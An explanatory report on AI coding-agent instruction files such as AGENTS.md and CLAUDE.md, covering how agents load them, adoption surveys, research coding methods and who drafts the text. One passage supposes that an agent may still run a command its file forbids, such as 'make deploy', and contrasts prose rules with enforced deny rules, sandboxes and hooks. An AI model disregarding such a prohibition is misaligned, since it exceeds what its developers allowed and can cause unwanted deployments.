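# What developers write in AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and Cursor rules files

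## What are these files, and what does a coding agent do with them?

Many software projects now keep a plain-text file in which developers tell AI coding agents how to work on the code. A typical one gives the command that builds the program, a few style conventions and some things to leave alone. The file is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of the two in about a quarter of popular, active projects on GitHub. The code editor Cursor and GitHub's assistant Copilot have their own formats. All of these are instruction files, though some researchers call them context files.

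A *repository* is the folder that holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Its top directory is the root. A *commit* is one recorded change in that history, with an author and a short message. On GitHub, people usually propose commits in a pull request, which somebody reviews before the changes become part of the main version.

A *coding agent* is a program that carries out programming tasks by using a language model to edit files and run commands. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Copilot. The program sends text to the model, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model for the next action.

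The *context window* is the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time. It has a maximum length, and it starts fresh with every session, so whatever a developer explained to the agent yesterday is gone unless the program puts it back. That is what an instruction file is for. Anthropic advises developers to write in CLAUDE.md what they would otherwise explain again, for instance after the agent makes the same mistake a second time. (Claude Code also saves notes that the model writes for itself, but those stay on the developer's machine, outside the repository.)

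### An invented example

Here is a short AGENTS.md for a project that does not exist:

```
# Tide tables

This service publishes tide tables for small harbours.

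## Working on the project

- Build: `make build`
- Use single quotes in Python code.
- Add a test for every bug you fix.
- Never run `make deploy`.
```

The hash signs and hyphens are Markdown, a light notation for headings and lists. None of the formats requires this layout. AGENTS.md has no required fields, and its website only suggests popular sections such as a project overview, build and test commands, code style and security considerations.

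Apart from its headings, the sample contains five *statements*. A statement is a single claim or instruction, regardless of line breaks. The first describes the project and doesn't instruct the agent to do anything. The build line gives a command without specifying when to run it, and Zarzycki classes commands and pointers like this as references. The other three are *directives*, which are statements with binding force: a style note, a plain instruction without "must" or "always", and a *prohibition*, which is an instruction not to do something.

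### Where the formats came from

Most vendors started with their own file name. Cursor's was `.cursorrules`, a single file in the root whose text went into every conversation. Cursor now treats it as a legacy format and directs users to `.cursor/rules/`, a directory that can hold any number of smaller rule files. Cursor's *Rules* lists four ways for such a rule to load: in every conversation, when the model judges it relevant, when the agent works on files that match a pattern such as `*.tsx`, or only when the user mentions it by name. The first reproduces the behaviour of `.cursorrules`, so it suits developers who are moving their old text across.

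GitHub Copilot has a similar split. Text in `.github/copilot-instructions.md` applies to every request in the repository, while each file under `.github/instructions/` starts with an `applyTo` line that specifies the paths it covers.

CLAUDE.md is the file for Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025. AGENTS.md is an attempt at a common name for these files. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) dates its adoption in Codex to May 2025 and its specification to August 2025. Several agent makers contributed to it, including OpenAI, Google and Cursor, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after it. Its promoters call it a README for agents, after the introductory document that projects write for human readers. They kept the two files separate so that build steps and test conventions would not clutter the README.

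Claude Code did not join this arrangement for more than a year. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* still stated that Claude Code read CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md, and recommended creating a CLAUDE.md that imports the other file. Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md directly in version 2.1.277, which Zarzycki dates to 18 September 2026, though some sessions, such as those on Amazon Bedrock, gained support a few versions later. Research on files from before that date therefore covers a period when developers generally needed a CLAUDE.md, even if only one line long, for Claude Code to load their rules automatically.

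The vendors' documentation from 2026 gives this picture of who reads what:

| File or directory | Programs that read it | When its text loads |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | Codex, Cursor, Copilot and many others; Claude Code by default only where it finds no CLAUDE.md | At the start; treatment of nested copies varies |
| `CLAUDE.md` | Claude Code, Cursor; Copilot, from the root | At the start; in Claude Code, nested copies load later |
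| `.claude/rules/` | Claude Code | At the start, or on opening a matching file if the rule names paths |
| `.cursorrules` (legacy) | Cursor | In every conversation |
| `.cursor/rules/` | Cursor | Depends on the rule's setting |
| `.github/copilot-instructions.md` | Copilot | With every request in the repository |
| `.github/instructions/` | Copilot | When the agent works on a matching file |

### What happens when a session starts

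Suppose the sample project sits in a directory called `tides/`, and a developer starts Claude Code in its subdirectory `tides/web/`. Going by Anthropic's description, roughly this happens:

1. The program gathers instructions from outside the repository: a file that the developer's organization may have installed on the machine, and the developer's personal `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`.
2. It looks in `tides/web/` and every directory above it for CLAUDE.md and for CLAUDE.local.md, a private variant that developers normally keep out of the shared repository.
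3. If it finds neither, it looks in the same directories for AGENTS.md.
4. It joins what it has found into one text, broadest scope first, so the file from `tides/` comes before the file from `tides/web/`. It inserts the contents of any imported files and, in a CLAUDE.md, strips out comment blocks meant for human maintainers.
5. It passes this text to the model as a user message, the same channel that carries the developer's own requests. The message follows the system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions.
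6. As the work goes on, it adds more. If the agent opens or edits a file in a lower directory that has its own CLAUDE.md, that text loads then. Rules that apply only to certain paths wait in the same way for a matching file.

In the third step, a private CLAUDE.local.md counts as a find, so a developer who adds one to a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops their own agent from reading the shared file, unless they change a setting. Two people working in the same repository can therefore have agents that have received different rules.

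According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads a personal file first, then at most one file from each directory, from the project's root down to the directory where the developer started it. It does this once per run, joining the files with blank lines. A developer who launches Codex from the root therefore gets the root file at the start but none of the nested ones. This fits poorly with the general rule on the format's website that the AGENTS.md closest to the edited file takes precedence. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot follows that rule more closely because it also searches the directories along the path to the file it is working on.

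When two files disagree, Claude Code gives the model both texts, and Anthropic warns that the model may follow either. OpenAI says that in Codex the later file overrides the earlier one because it comes later in the combined prompt, but the earlier text is still there. In both tools, then, precedence depends on how the model interprets the combined text. Codex has one mechanism that resolves the conflict before the model sees the prompt. If a directory contains a file named `AGENTS.override.md`, Codex includes that file and leaves out the ordinary AGENTS.md in the same directory.

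Some text can also fail to reach the model because the files are too long. Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, roughly five thousand English words, unless the developer raises the limit. It adds the most specific files last, so those would be the ones left out. At launch, Claude Code loads each CLAUDE.md in full if it is no larger than 4 MiB, a limit hardly any handwritten file will exceed. It is stricter with files that load later, from subdirectories or by path. A model with a context window of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) receives only the first 40,000 characters of such a file, plus an instruction to read the rest.

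Anthropic notes that changes to CLAUDE.md do not take effect during a session. One exception is when Claude Code compacts a long conversation to free up space. It then rereads the root CLAUDE.md from disk, but nested files and path-specific rules return only when the agent next accesses the relevant part of the project.

The file in a public repository can therefore differ from the text the model receives. A researcher who downloads the root AGENTS.md cannot see personal files or organization-wide rules, or tell which nested files the agent loaded on a given day. Zarzycki says that the census measures what the root files contain, not agent use or the instructions agents receive at run time.

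### Imports, links and pointers

Developers who use several agents can avoid maintaining the same text twice by importing one file into another. The line `@AGENTS.md` in CLAUDE.md makes Claude Code insert all of AGENTS.md at launch, and imported files can import other files, up to four steps deep. Moving parts of a long file into imports makes it tidier, but the model still receives the same amount of text.

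Another remedy is to make one file a symbolic link, or pointer, to the other, so that CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md open the same text. This is simple on macOS and Linux. Anthropic warns that on Windows, Git may check out the link as a plain one-line file unless the user has enabled symbolic links, and the instructions are then missing from that copy of the project.

Some developers write a sentence in CLAUDE.md asking the agent to read AGENTS.md. The program doesn't insert the contents of AGENTS.md in this case, so the rules enter the context only if the model follows the instruction and opens the file. This makes it the least reliable of the three methods, although they look much alike to someone browsing the repository.

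These arrangements are so common that counting each file separately would record many projects' rules twice. Of the 2,388 repositories in which Zarzycki found both files, CLAUDE.md relied on AGENTS.md through a link, an import or a pointer in 1,540, and the reverse was true in 182. Only 598 had two files with content of their own. Zarzycki instead counts *instruction sets*. An instruction set is the combined content of a repository's root AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, with links and thin imports resolved so that no text is counted twice.

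### Text for the model, settings for the program

The last line of the sample file is "Never run `make deploy`." The model may still reply with exactly that command halfway through a task. The rule was part of the text from which the model produced its reply, but it has no further effect once the reply is written, because the program does not ordinarily compare the command with the file before running it.

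A *built-in control* acts at that later point. It is a setting of the agent program that restricts an action without relying on the model's judgment. In Claude Code, a developer can add a deny rule for `make deploy`, and the program will then refuse a matching command however the model arrived at it. A sandbox confines the agent's commands to a limited part of the machine. Hooks are small scripts that the program runs at fixed moments, such as before each action, and they can block the action. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. It does promise that settings are enforced whatever the model decides. Anthropic therefore advises organizations to put blocked commands and file paths in the settings, and code style and reminders about handling data in CLAUDE.md.

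Controls cover fewer kinds of instruction than prose does, though. A deny rule has to name a command, tool or path that the program can recognize, and it blocks only what matches. "Add a test for every bug you fix" can't be written that way. A hook could run the tests before each commit, but judging whether a new test covers the bug requires reading both. Text is therefore the practical option for much of what developers want to tell an agent.

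Administrators can use these files to make sure that instructions reach the model, but not that the model follows them. Cursor lets companies mark team rules as "enforced", which means that employees cannot turn them off in their settings. The term can mislead, because the rules are still free-form text that the model interprets like any other. Similarly, developers cannot exclude Anthropic's organization-wide CLAUDE.md with the setting that skips other instruction files, but its contents are still guidance.

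## How common are the files, and how have researchers counted what is in them?

Zarzycki's figure is about a quarter, but other researchers have estimated 5%, 15% and more than half. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers looked at different projects at different times. A study's *sampling frame* is the set of repositories from which it draws its files.

Zarzycki looked at public repositories in thirteen programming languages that had at least 1,000 stars and a change pushed in the previous 90 days. Stars are GitHub users' bookmarks, and researchers use the number of stars as a rough measure of popularity. On 16 October 2026, GitHub's search returned 22,854 such repositories, of which 6,006 (26.3%) had at least one of the two files in the root. The share rose from 23.2% of repositories with fewer than 5,000 stars to 59.6% of those with more than 100,000, though the top group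 had only 89 repositories. The files were also more common in TypeScript projects (40.8%) than in C projects (13.0%).

Cursor's formats are rare among these repositories. Zarzycki found rule files in `.cursor/rules/` in 347 repositories (1.5%) and the older `.cursorrules` in 94 (0.4%). Counting these, Copilot's files and the other formats on the list raises the overall share to only 29.1%.

### Why the estimates differ

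Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, found a context file in only 466 of 10,000 repositories, about 5%. The figure is probably low because they collected their data in 2025. An unusual sample is unlikely to explain it, since they chose projects that ranked high on both popularity and maturity and looked for four formats. Zarzycki's file histories support this explanation. By the end of 2025, 1,295 of the 6,006 adopters had added their first file, which is 5.7% of the whole sampling frame. The comparison is rough because it misses files that projects later deleted and relies on projects' popularity in 2026.

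*Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás, 2026) starts from AIDev, a dataset of 116,211 repositories in which coding agents had opened pull requests by the end of July 2025. It reports that 21.7% of repositories had at least one of five kinds of artifact, which include pull-request templates and CODEOWNERS files (lists of who reviews changes to which part of a project). Many projects had those before coding agents existed. The share with instruction files, in any of the common formats, is 16.2%. Zarzycki cites the 21.7% figure as an adoption estimate for agent-using repositories, though it covers more than instruction files.

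Even that average hides a steep gradient:

| Stars | Share of the 116,211 repositories | Share with an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 2.4% | 51.2% |
| 10 to 100 | 3.2% | 36.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 13.7% | 26.8% |
| None | 80.7% | 12.6% |

Díaz and colleagues tried to download every repository in the top group and 1,000 from each of the others. Of the 5,435 they obtained, 2,093 (38.5%) had an instruction file. They then weighted each group by its real size, which brought the figure down to 16.2%. Repositories without stars, most of them personal experiments or one-off projects, carry four fifths of the weight in that estimate.

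The 51.2% in the top row is well above Zarzycki's 29.1% for a similar list of formats, although Zarzycki required ten times as many stars. This is probably because every repository in AIDev had already received work from an agent. Díaz and colleagues add that these projects were early users of agents and probably of instruction files too, so their estimates may be too high even for agent-using repositories in general. The bottom of the table also has a survivorship problem, because 14.4% of the sampled repositories without stars were no longer available by August 2026, compared with 2.7% of the popular ones. Nobody knows whether the missing repositories had instruction files.

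Selecting repositories without a popularity threshold gives a figure in between. For *GHAgentFiles*, Cardoen, Mens and Decan took repositories that were at least a year old and had at least 300 commits, including at least one in the past year. Of 165,281 candidates, 24,836 (15%) had context files on 1 July 2026.

### Growth to November 2026

*The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) used GitHub's code search to count files instead of taking a sample. On 27 November 2026, the search returned 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public repositories, excluding forks (copies of other people's repositories) and archived projects. In August 2025, the format's website had given the result of the same search as "over 20k". The number therefore grew 70-fold in fifteen months, or by about a third per month on average. How it grew between those dates is less certain. The website showed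 "over 20k" until early December 2025 and "over 60k" from January, so the early points on the curve depend partly on when somebody updated the page.

These are counts of files, and only 719,000 of the files were in the root of a repository, where there can be at most one. The rest were in subdirectories, and a large project can have dozens. OpenAI's main repository once had 88. The same search found 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files, and slightly more repositories had a root CLAUDE.md than a root AGENTS.md. We can't calculate an adoption rate from these counts without a matching total of repositories, and they include files from many small personal projects.

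Sharma also checked the 100 most-starred repositories and found an instruction file in 52, up from 47 two months earlier. That share is a little below Zarzycki's 59.6%, probably because some of GitHub's most popular repositories are reading lists and tutorials, which Zarzycki's language filter would mostly remove. Projects sometimes remove their instruction files, as OpenAI did when it deleted the root AGENTS.md from Codex's own repository at the end of September 2026.

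### Five sets of files

Researchers have read the files, or had a model read them, in very different collections. Zarzycki's is the largest collection whose statements have been sorted into categories. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) drew on AIDev, as Díaz and colleagues did, but kept only repositories with at least five stars. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) studied Cursor rules, and *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered Cursor and four other code editors built around AI. GHAgentFiles is a dataset for other researchers that includes every revision of every file.

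| Study | Frame | What they counted | Who assigned the categories | Date of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | 22,854 repositories with at least 1,000 stars and recent activity | 341,852 statements in 6,577 files | Language models; one person checked 60 statements | October 2026 |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 8,370 AIDev repositories with at least 5 stars | 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories; content of 332 files | Two people, with a third to settle disputes | 2025 |
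| Jiang and Nam | Public GitHub repositories with at least one star | Lines of text in 1,876 rule files from 401 repositories | Two people for 30 repositories, a language model for all 401 | 2025 |
| Cai and colleagues | Projects whose authors say they built them with an AI editor | 7,310 rules in 325 files from 83 projects | One author, who discussed doubtful cases with another | October 2025 |
| Cardoen and colleagues | 165,281 repositories with at least 300 commits | 72,100 file histories with 239,240 revisions | No content categories; three people checked 666 files | July 2026 |

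Cai and colleagues studied the narrowest set of projects. They searched project descriptions and READMEs for phrases such as "by cursor", which produced 25,587 results for the five editors together. They then filtered out tutorials, toy projects, projects without rule files, and repositories about other kinds of cursor, such as mouse pointers. After a manual check, 83 projects remained, 46 of which used Cursor. According to one README, AI agents created and maintain the entire project. Developers who mention their AI editor in this way are presumably keener on the tools than average. They also may not have written all of the text in their rule files, because Amazon's editor Kiro, which 25 of the projects used, generates three standard files automatically. Cai and colleagues excluded the one about the product and kept the other two.

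Jiang and Nam searched for files ending in `.mdc`, the extension that Cursor uses in its rules directory, so their sample leaves out projects that had only the older `.cursorrules` file. They started with 487 repositories and removed some, including 43 with non-English files and 11 whose `.mdc` files were unrelated to Cursor, such as settings for SD cards. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also replaced any non-English file in the sample they read, so neither study shows what developers write in Chinese or Japanese.

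Cardoen and colleagues ran the broadest search, looking in every directory for the file formats of six agents. They then checked a random sample to see whether the files were really for agents. All three authors answered "yes" for 76.4% of the sample and "maybe" for 15.9%, typically because a file might also serve human contributors. None answered "no" for any file. Their overall totals, 142,294 histories and 401,873 revisions, also include skill files (instructions for one kind of task) and definitions of subagents. The table gives the figures for context files alone.

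### Public and private repositories

All of these collections come from public repositories, which researchers can download. Most professional programming takes place in private repositories, and there is no comparable count for those. Popular open-source projects receive pull requests from strangers, so their maintainers may have more reason than a company team to write about contribution etiquette. A company may write more about production systems and customer data, and it can also keep its general rules outside its repositories.

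It's hard to guess which way this skews any particular number. Jiang and Nam found that 73% of the repositories they studied belonged to organization accounts, so public code doesn't come only from hobbyists, but an organization's public code isn't necessarily typical of its private code. Cai and colleagues also surveyed 99 practitioners. A survey can reach people who work on private code, but it records what they report about their rules rather than the rules themselves. The percentages from these studies are best read as describing public projects.

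### Files, repositories and directives

The studies also report shares of different things. Suppose there are only three projects in the world:

- The tide-table service has one file with three directives, one of them a prohibition.
- A web shop has one file with 36 directives, one of them a prohibition.
- A game has eight Cursor rule files with 21 directives between them and no prohibitions.

Two of the three repositories (67%) and two of the ten files (20%) contain a prohibition, and prohibitions make up two of the 60 directives (3%). Zarzycki often computes the share within each repository and then averages the results, so that long files do not dominate, which gives 12% here. All four figures are correct, but a reader who compared the 67% from one study with the 3% from another could wrongly conclude that developers had changed their habits.

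Cursor's measured share depends partly on whether a study counts repositories or files. In Zarzycki's census, 1.5% of repositories have a Cursor rules directory. In GHAgentFiles, Cursor accounts for 12% of all current context files. Jiang and Nam found an average of 4.7 rule files per repository, and each of those adds to a count of files. The census and GHAgentFiles also drew on different sets of repositories.

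Longer files are also more likely to mention any given thing at least once. If each directive had a 5% chance of being a prohibition, a file with ten directives would have a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a file with fifty would have a 92% chance. The share of files with prohibitions can therefore rise simply because the files got longer.

Researchers divide the text in different ways. Jiang and Nam treat each line as one item, reasoning that developers tend to put one idea on a line. Cai and colleagues keep lines together if they make no sense apart. For example, they count "When suggesting code or solutions:" and the six numbered steps that follow it as a single rule, which coding by line could split into as many as seven items. Zarzycki also divides the text by meaning, into statements, but uses a language model to do it.

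### How far two readers agree

Sorting instructions into categories takes judgment, so researchers usually have two people code the same text and report how often they agree. Some of that agreement is luck. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure that takes the luck out:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the coders agree. P<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

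When a subject is rare, a high percentage of agreement between coders is weak evidence that they identify it consistently. Suppose two coders each mark 10 out of 100 statements as being about security, and five of these are the same. They disagree on ten statements and agree on the other 90. If each had marked 10 statements at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because both would have left most statements unmarked (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre.

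Díaz and colleagues committed in advance to a minimum agreement of 0.60 for their own coding of 150 repositories, and to dropping any category that still fell short after they corrected its definition. Jiang and Nam reached 0.71 with each other on 30 repositories. They then had one of Google's Gemini models label every line in all 401 repositories three times and took the majority vote. On the original 30, the model's labels agreed with the two researchers' at 0.64 and 0.65. Those values are respectable, but the categories and the examples in the model's prompt came from the same 30 repositories, so agreement on the other 371 could well be lower.

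Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues report plain agreement of 80.3%, with 438 disagreements over 2,227 labels. This figure can't be compared with a kappa. It also leaves out the many times that both readers decided a category did not apply, because it is a percentage of the labels assigned. A third person then resolved every disagreement, which makes theirs the most thorough human reading of the five. Cai and colleagues report kappas as high as 0.86, but for later judgments about how rules changed. Two of them sorted the 7,310 rules by discussion, and the paper gives no measure of agreement for that step.

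### When the models agree with each other

Zarzycki used three Anthropic models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Haiku, the cheapest, coded the whole corpus. Sonnet coded a sample of 1,198 files, and all three models coded 2,151 statements as a test. Sonnet and Opus agreed at kappas between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the question. Haiku agreed less well with Sonnet, at 0.47 to 0.81, so most of the headline percentages rest on Sonnet's sample, weighted to represent the full population.

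Zarzycki then personally coded 60 statements before looking at the models' answers. Leaving aside references such as bare commands, Zarzycki agreed with the models 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a description or a rule. They agreed only 43–50% of the time on which of ten subject areas a statement belonged to. Part of the difficulty is that some statements can be read in two ways. In the sample file from the tide-table project, "Build: `make build`" is a reference by Zarzycki's definition, but somebody reading it quickly could take it as an instruction to build the program that way.

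The test covered only 60 statements, so chance alone could move such a percentage by about twelve points in either direction. It also used a single reviewer, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed on the same ten areas. Still, the gap is too wide to ignore. Kappa measures consistency, and three models from one company can consistently read a line in a way that a developer would not. Zarzycki draws the same conclusion and describes the subject categories as defined by the models. The adoption figures don't have this problem, since checking whether a file exists takes no interpretation. The division into statements also caused little trouble. The reviewer accepted the boundaries of 55 of the 60, though it's easier to approve a proposed boundary than to choose the same one independently.

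### Correcting for a known error rate

If a model's mistakes are measurable, a researcher can allow for them. Zarzycki had Haiku apply the 16 content types of Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues to the census files, and first tried it on 324 files that those researchers had labelled by hand. The model assigned labels more freely than the human readers had. To correct for this, Zarzycki used the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

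p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here q is the share of files the model gives a label, and p is the estimated share that should have it. Se, the *sensitivity*, is the proportion the model labels among files that should have the label. Sp, the *specificity*, is the proportion it leaves unlabeled among files that should not.

Suppose the model labels 30% of files as dealing with debugging, and both Se and Sp are 0.90. Then p = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. In a sample of 1,000 files, this means 250 deal with debugging. The model correctly labels 225 of them and wrongly labels 75 of the other 750, so it reports 300 in all. The 75 false alarms outnumber the 25 misses because three times as many files don't deal with debugging as do.

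With the real error rates, the correction can be large. Haiku found debugging instructions in 31.0% of files, but the corrected estimate is 17%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 27%. For maintenance, the correction raised the estimate from 53.9% to 84%, with a much wider interval of 55% to 100%. The formula becomes unstable when a model is barely better than guessing, because Se + Sp − 1 is then close to zero and small errors in the measured rates change the estimate a lot.

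The formula also assumes that the model makes mistakes at the same rate in both collections. But the 324 reference files date from 2025 and come from projects already using agents, while the census covers popular projects in general a year later. The formula corrects only the total and doesn't identify which 75 of the 300 labelled files the model got wrong.

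## Who writes the text: developers, generators or the agents themselves?

Counting the rules in these files does not show who wrote them. Researchers often describe the text as the developers' own. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025), an early study of CLAUDE.md files, found a system overview in half of the files and discussed it as information that "developers provide". The study left interviews and surveys to future work. But a coding agent can write such an overview after reading the code, and several agents have a command for drafting the whole file.

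### What `/init` writes

Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode each have an `/init` command. The command is a stored prompt for writing or improving an instruction file, according to the blog post *Build your own /init command*.

Claude Code drafts a CLAUDE.md after reading the project's package files, documentation, configuration and code structure, according to Anthropic's *Using CLAUDE.md files*. The draft contains the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. If the project already has rules for Cursor or Copilot, Claude Code includes the relevant parts, so a generated file can contain rules that a person wrote for another tool. If a CLAUDE.md already exists, Claude Code suggests improvements instead of replacing it. An optional newer version of this process asks the developer questions and shows a proposal before writing anything.

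The stored prompt affects what the file contains. Another blog post, *opencode init prompt* (2026), reproduces the prompt OpenCode used in January 2026. It requests commands for building, checking and testing the code, plus code style guidelines, and sets a target of about 150 lines. It contains nothing about forbidden actions, deployment or passwords. According to *AGENTS.md Beyond /init* (2026), Codex's draft covers code style and commit guidelines but no security constraints. Both sources are personal blogs, and vendors can change their prompts at any time. OpenAI lists "do-not rules" among the contents of a good AGENTS.md and tells developers to edit the draft.

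If the developers of the tide-table service had run such a command, the model could have found `make build` in the Makefile, where the project defines its `make` commands, and inferred the single quotes from existing code. It would have found `make deploy` there too, but probably no sign that an agent should never run it. The model might have guessed that rule, but a developer who had once published half-finished tables to every harbour would know it from experience.

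Claude Code has a command that drafts a CLAUDE.md from the code, and Anthropic advises developers to refine the draft with instructions that the model wouldn't discover on its own. Claude Code's `/doctor` checkup command proposes cutting directory layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews from a shared CLAUDE.md, because the model can work them out from the code. It keeps pitfalls, rationale and conventions that differ from a tool's defaults.

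Developers can also have the agent write for them without `/init`, by saying "add this to CLAUDE.md" during a session or by using `/import` to copy in another agent's instructions. The wording in the file may not show that either method was used.

### Text that frameworks insert

Software adds some of the text without anybody requesting it. The web framework Next.js has done this since version 16.3 through `next dev`, the local server developers run while they work. When the server detects a coding agent, it adds a block to the project's AGENTS.md if the block isn't already there. Under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know", the block warns that the framework may differ from the model's training data and tells the agent to read the bundled documentation before writing any code.

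The server writes the block between two comment markers and doesn't change anything outside them. If a developer deletes the block, the server writes it again unless the developer has turned off the feature in the project's configuration. The block also includes a note that deleting the block is futile and that committing it keeps the project tidy. An agent preparing a commit will have read this note too.

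At first, the server never changed a block once it was in place. Since a later change, *Refresh outdated agent-rules blocks on next dev and codemod upgrade*, it also replaces any block whose text differs from the official version. This overwrites a project's own edits between the markers, and the file's history can show a rule change that nobody on the project made. An earlier version of the block had the heading ["ALWAYS read docs before coding"], which a researcher counting mandatory rules could easily mistake for the project's own emphasis.

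Vercel, the company behind Next.js, says it wants the text there because models haven't seen the framework's newest functions in training and so write incorrect or outdated code. In Vercel's own tests, agents passed every task when AGENTS.md contained an index of the documentation, compared with at most 79% when the same knowledge was in a skill file. Most projects that use Next.js presumably want current code as well, but the framework's makers decided to put this rule in the file and wrote it.

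### Traces in the census

Zarzycki searched the text and history of the instruction sets for signs of where they came from:

| Trace | Method of detection | Share of instruction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Generator signature | The opening line of Claude Code's `/init`, or the set of headings from Codex's | 15.8% |
| Tool-inserted block | The markers that the tool puts around its text | 1.6% |
| Shared paragraph | At least 80 characters, identical in the files of three or more owners | 3.4% |
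| Near-duplicate | A similarity score of at least 0.8 with another owner's file | 1.0% |
| AI-marked creation | A coding agent's signature on the commit that created the file | 17.7% |
| Any of these | | 33.1% |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last two rows leave out 56 of the 5,998 sets because their files had no usable history.

Of the 948 sets with a generator signature, 692 contain the exact opening line of Claude Code's `/init`, and 146 have Codex's headings. Most of the rest have Claude Code's line with another agent's name in it. A fixed sentence is easy to search for, but headings are weaker evidence because a developer could choose the same ones independently. Drafts from other tools have no known signature. The 15.8% therefore mainly measures how many projects used Claude Code's generator and kept its first line. The share falls from 17.1% among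 the least popular repositories in the census to 9.4% among the most popular.

Tool-inserted blocks appeared in 93 sets, and 44 of those had the Next.js block. The build tools Turborepo and Nx, the Laravel Boost package and the issue tracker beads insert similar blocks.

The search for shared paragraphs excluded generators' stock lines and licence texts. About half of the sets with a shared paragraph also had a generator signature or a tool's block. The text shared among the other 104 included behavioural guidelines for coding agents, which Zarzycki found in 32 sets. Their developers may have copied these guidelines from one another or from a common source.

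A commit is *AI-marked* if its message or author address carries the signature of Claude, Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Aider or Gemini. The signature is usually a "co-authored by" line at the end of the message. AI-marked commits created 17.7% of the sets, and 41.7% had at least one AI-marked commit when later edits are included. Of all 106,279 commits that touched the files, 24.5% were AI-marked, though projects that frequently revise their files have more weight in that figure.

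Detection from commit markers also favours Claude Code. Among adopters with any AI-marked commit in their latest hundred, 88.0% had a Claude marker. That may partly reflect how many people use Claude Code, but agents also differ in whether they add a signature by default. Claude Code users can change the attribution text in its settings, and 7.5% of repositories with rules on commit messages prohibit crediting an AI in them.

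### Why the traces don't settle authorship

Commit markers miss many AI-drafted sets. Zarzycki counted 1,166 sets with some trace in the text, 1,054 that began in an AI-marked commit, and 1,967 with either, so at most 253 had both. This means at least 695 of the 948 sets with a generator signature, nearly three quarters, began in a commit without an AI marker. Most of their developers probably ran `/init` and then committed the draft by hand.

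Text that a person wrote can also carry a marker. A developer may write the whole file and ask Claude Code to commit it, which can add the signature. In other cases, an agent may only have moved the text. In 396 repositories that started with CLAUDE.md, the developers later turned that file into a pointer to AGENTS.md, and about two thirds of these conversions happened in the commit that created AGENTS.md. If an agent made such a commit, the new file counts as AI-marked at creation, even if a person wrote its contents a year earlier.

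Developers or their agents had edited 82.4% of the sets with a generator signature after creation, compared with 81.7% of those without. Zarzycki didn't adjust these shares for age, and changing a single word counts as an edit. Developers can keep a file's generated first line while replacing everything below it, so a signature is evidence of how the file began but poor evidence of who wrote its current rules.

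The 33.1% is therefore not an estimate of how many files are machine-written, and it isn't a reliable minimum either, because some of the matches will be false. Zarzycki calls the matches traces of reuse or assistance and does not classify whole files as human or machine-written. A file from a real project may be partly written by a developer and partly generated, which is also a problem for experiments that compare "developer-written" files with generated ones.

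### What developers report

The most direct evidence comes from the survey by Cai and colleagues, who asked 99 practitioners how they create their rule files. Respondents could choose several answers:

| Strategy | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Generate rules with AI, then refine them | 71.7% |
| Add a rule only when the AI makes a mistake | 48.5% |
| Copy rules from other projects or templates and modify them | 38.4% |
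| Write rules from scratch | 35.4% |

The share of respondents who use AI to draft rules is more than twice the share of instruction sets in the census with any trace of it. The survey covers people's habits, while the census covers projects' files, and the two draw on different groups. Cai and colleagues invited people whose public commits had touched an AI editor's rule files. Cursor was the most common tool among respondents, and only ten mentioned Claude Code and seven Codex. Fewer than 5% of the 2,140 invitations led to a usable response, and people who answer a survey about AI rules may be unusually keen on AI. Still, we would expect such a gap if most AI drafting leaves no trace.

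The answers can also overlap, since the same person can start with a generated draft, paste in a colleague's rules, and add a line each time the agent breaks something. "Refine" could mean anything from fixing a typo to rewriting the file, and the survey didn't ask how much of the draft developers kept.

### Reading a rule as a decision

None of these studies directly compares drafted files with handwritten ones, so we can't estimate how much drafting affects the counts. Such a comparison would be difficult because a file without traces of AI may still have come from a model. The census provides two pieces of indirect evidence. In 484 repositories with separate AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, the share of descriptions was 6.3 percentage points higher in CLAUDE.md. Across the census, CLAUDE.md files were also more likely to begin in an AI-marked commit (22.7%, compared with 13.5% for AGENTS.md).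 These differences would fit if generated drafts tend to describe more and instruct less, but Zarzycki didn't test that explanation.

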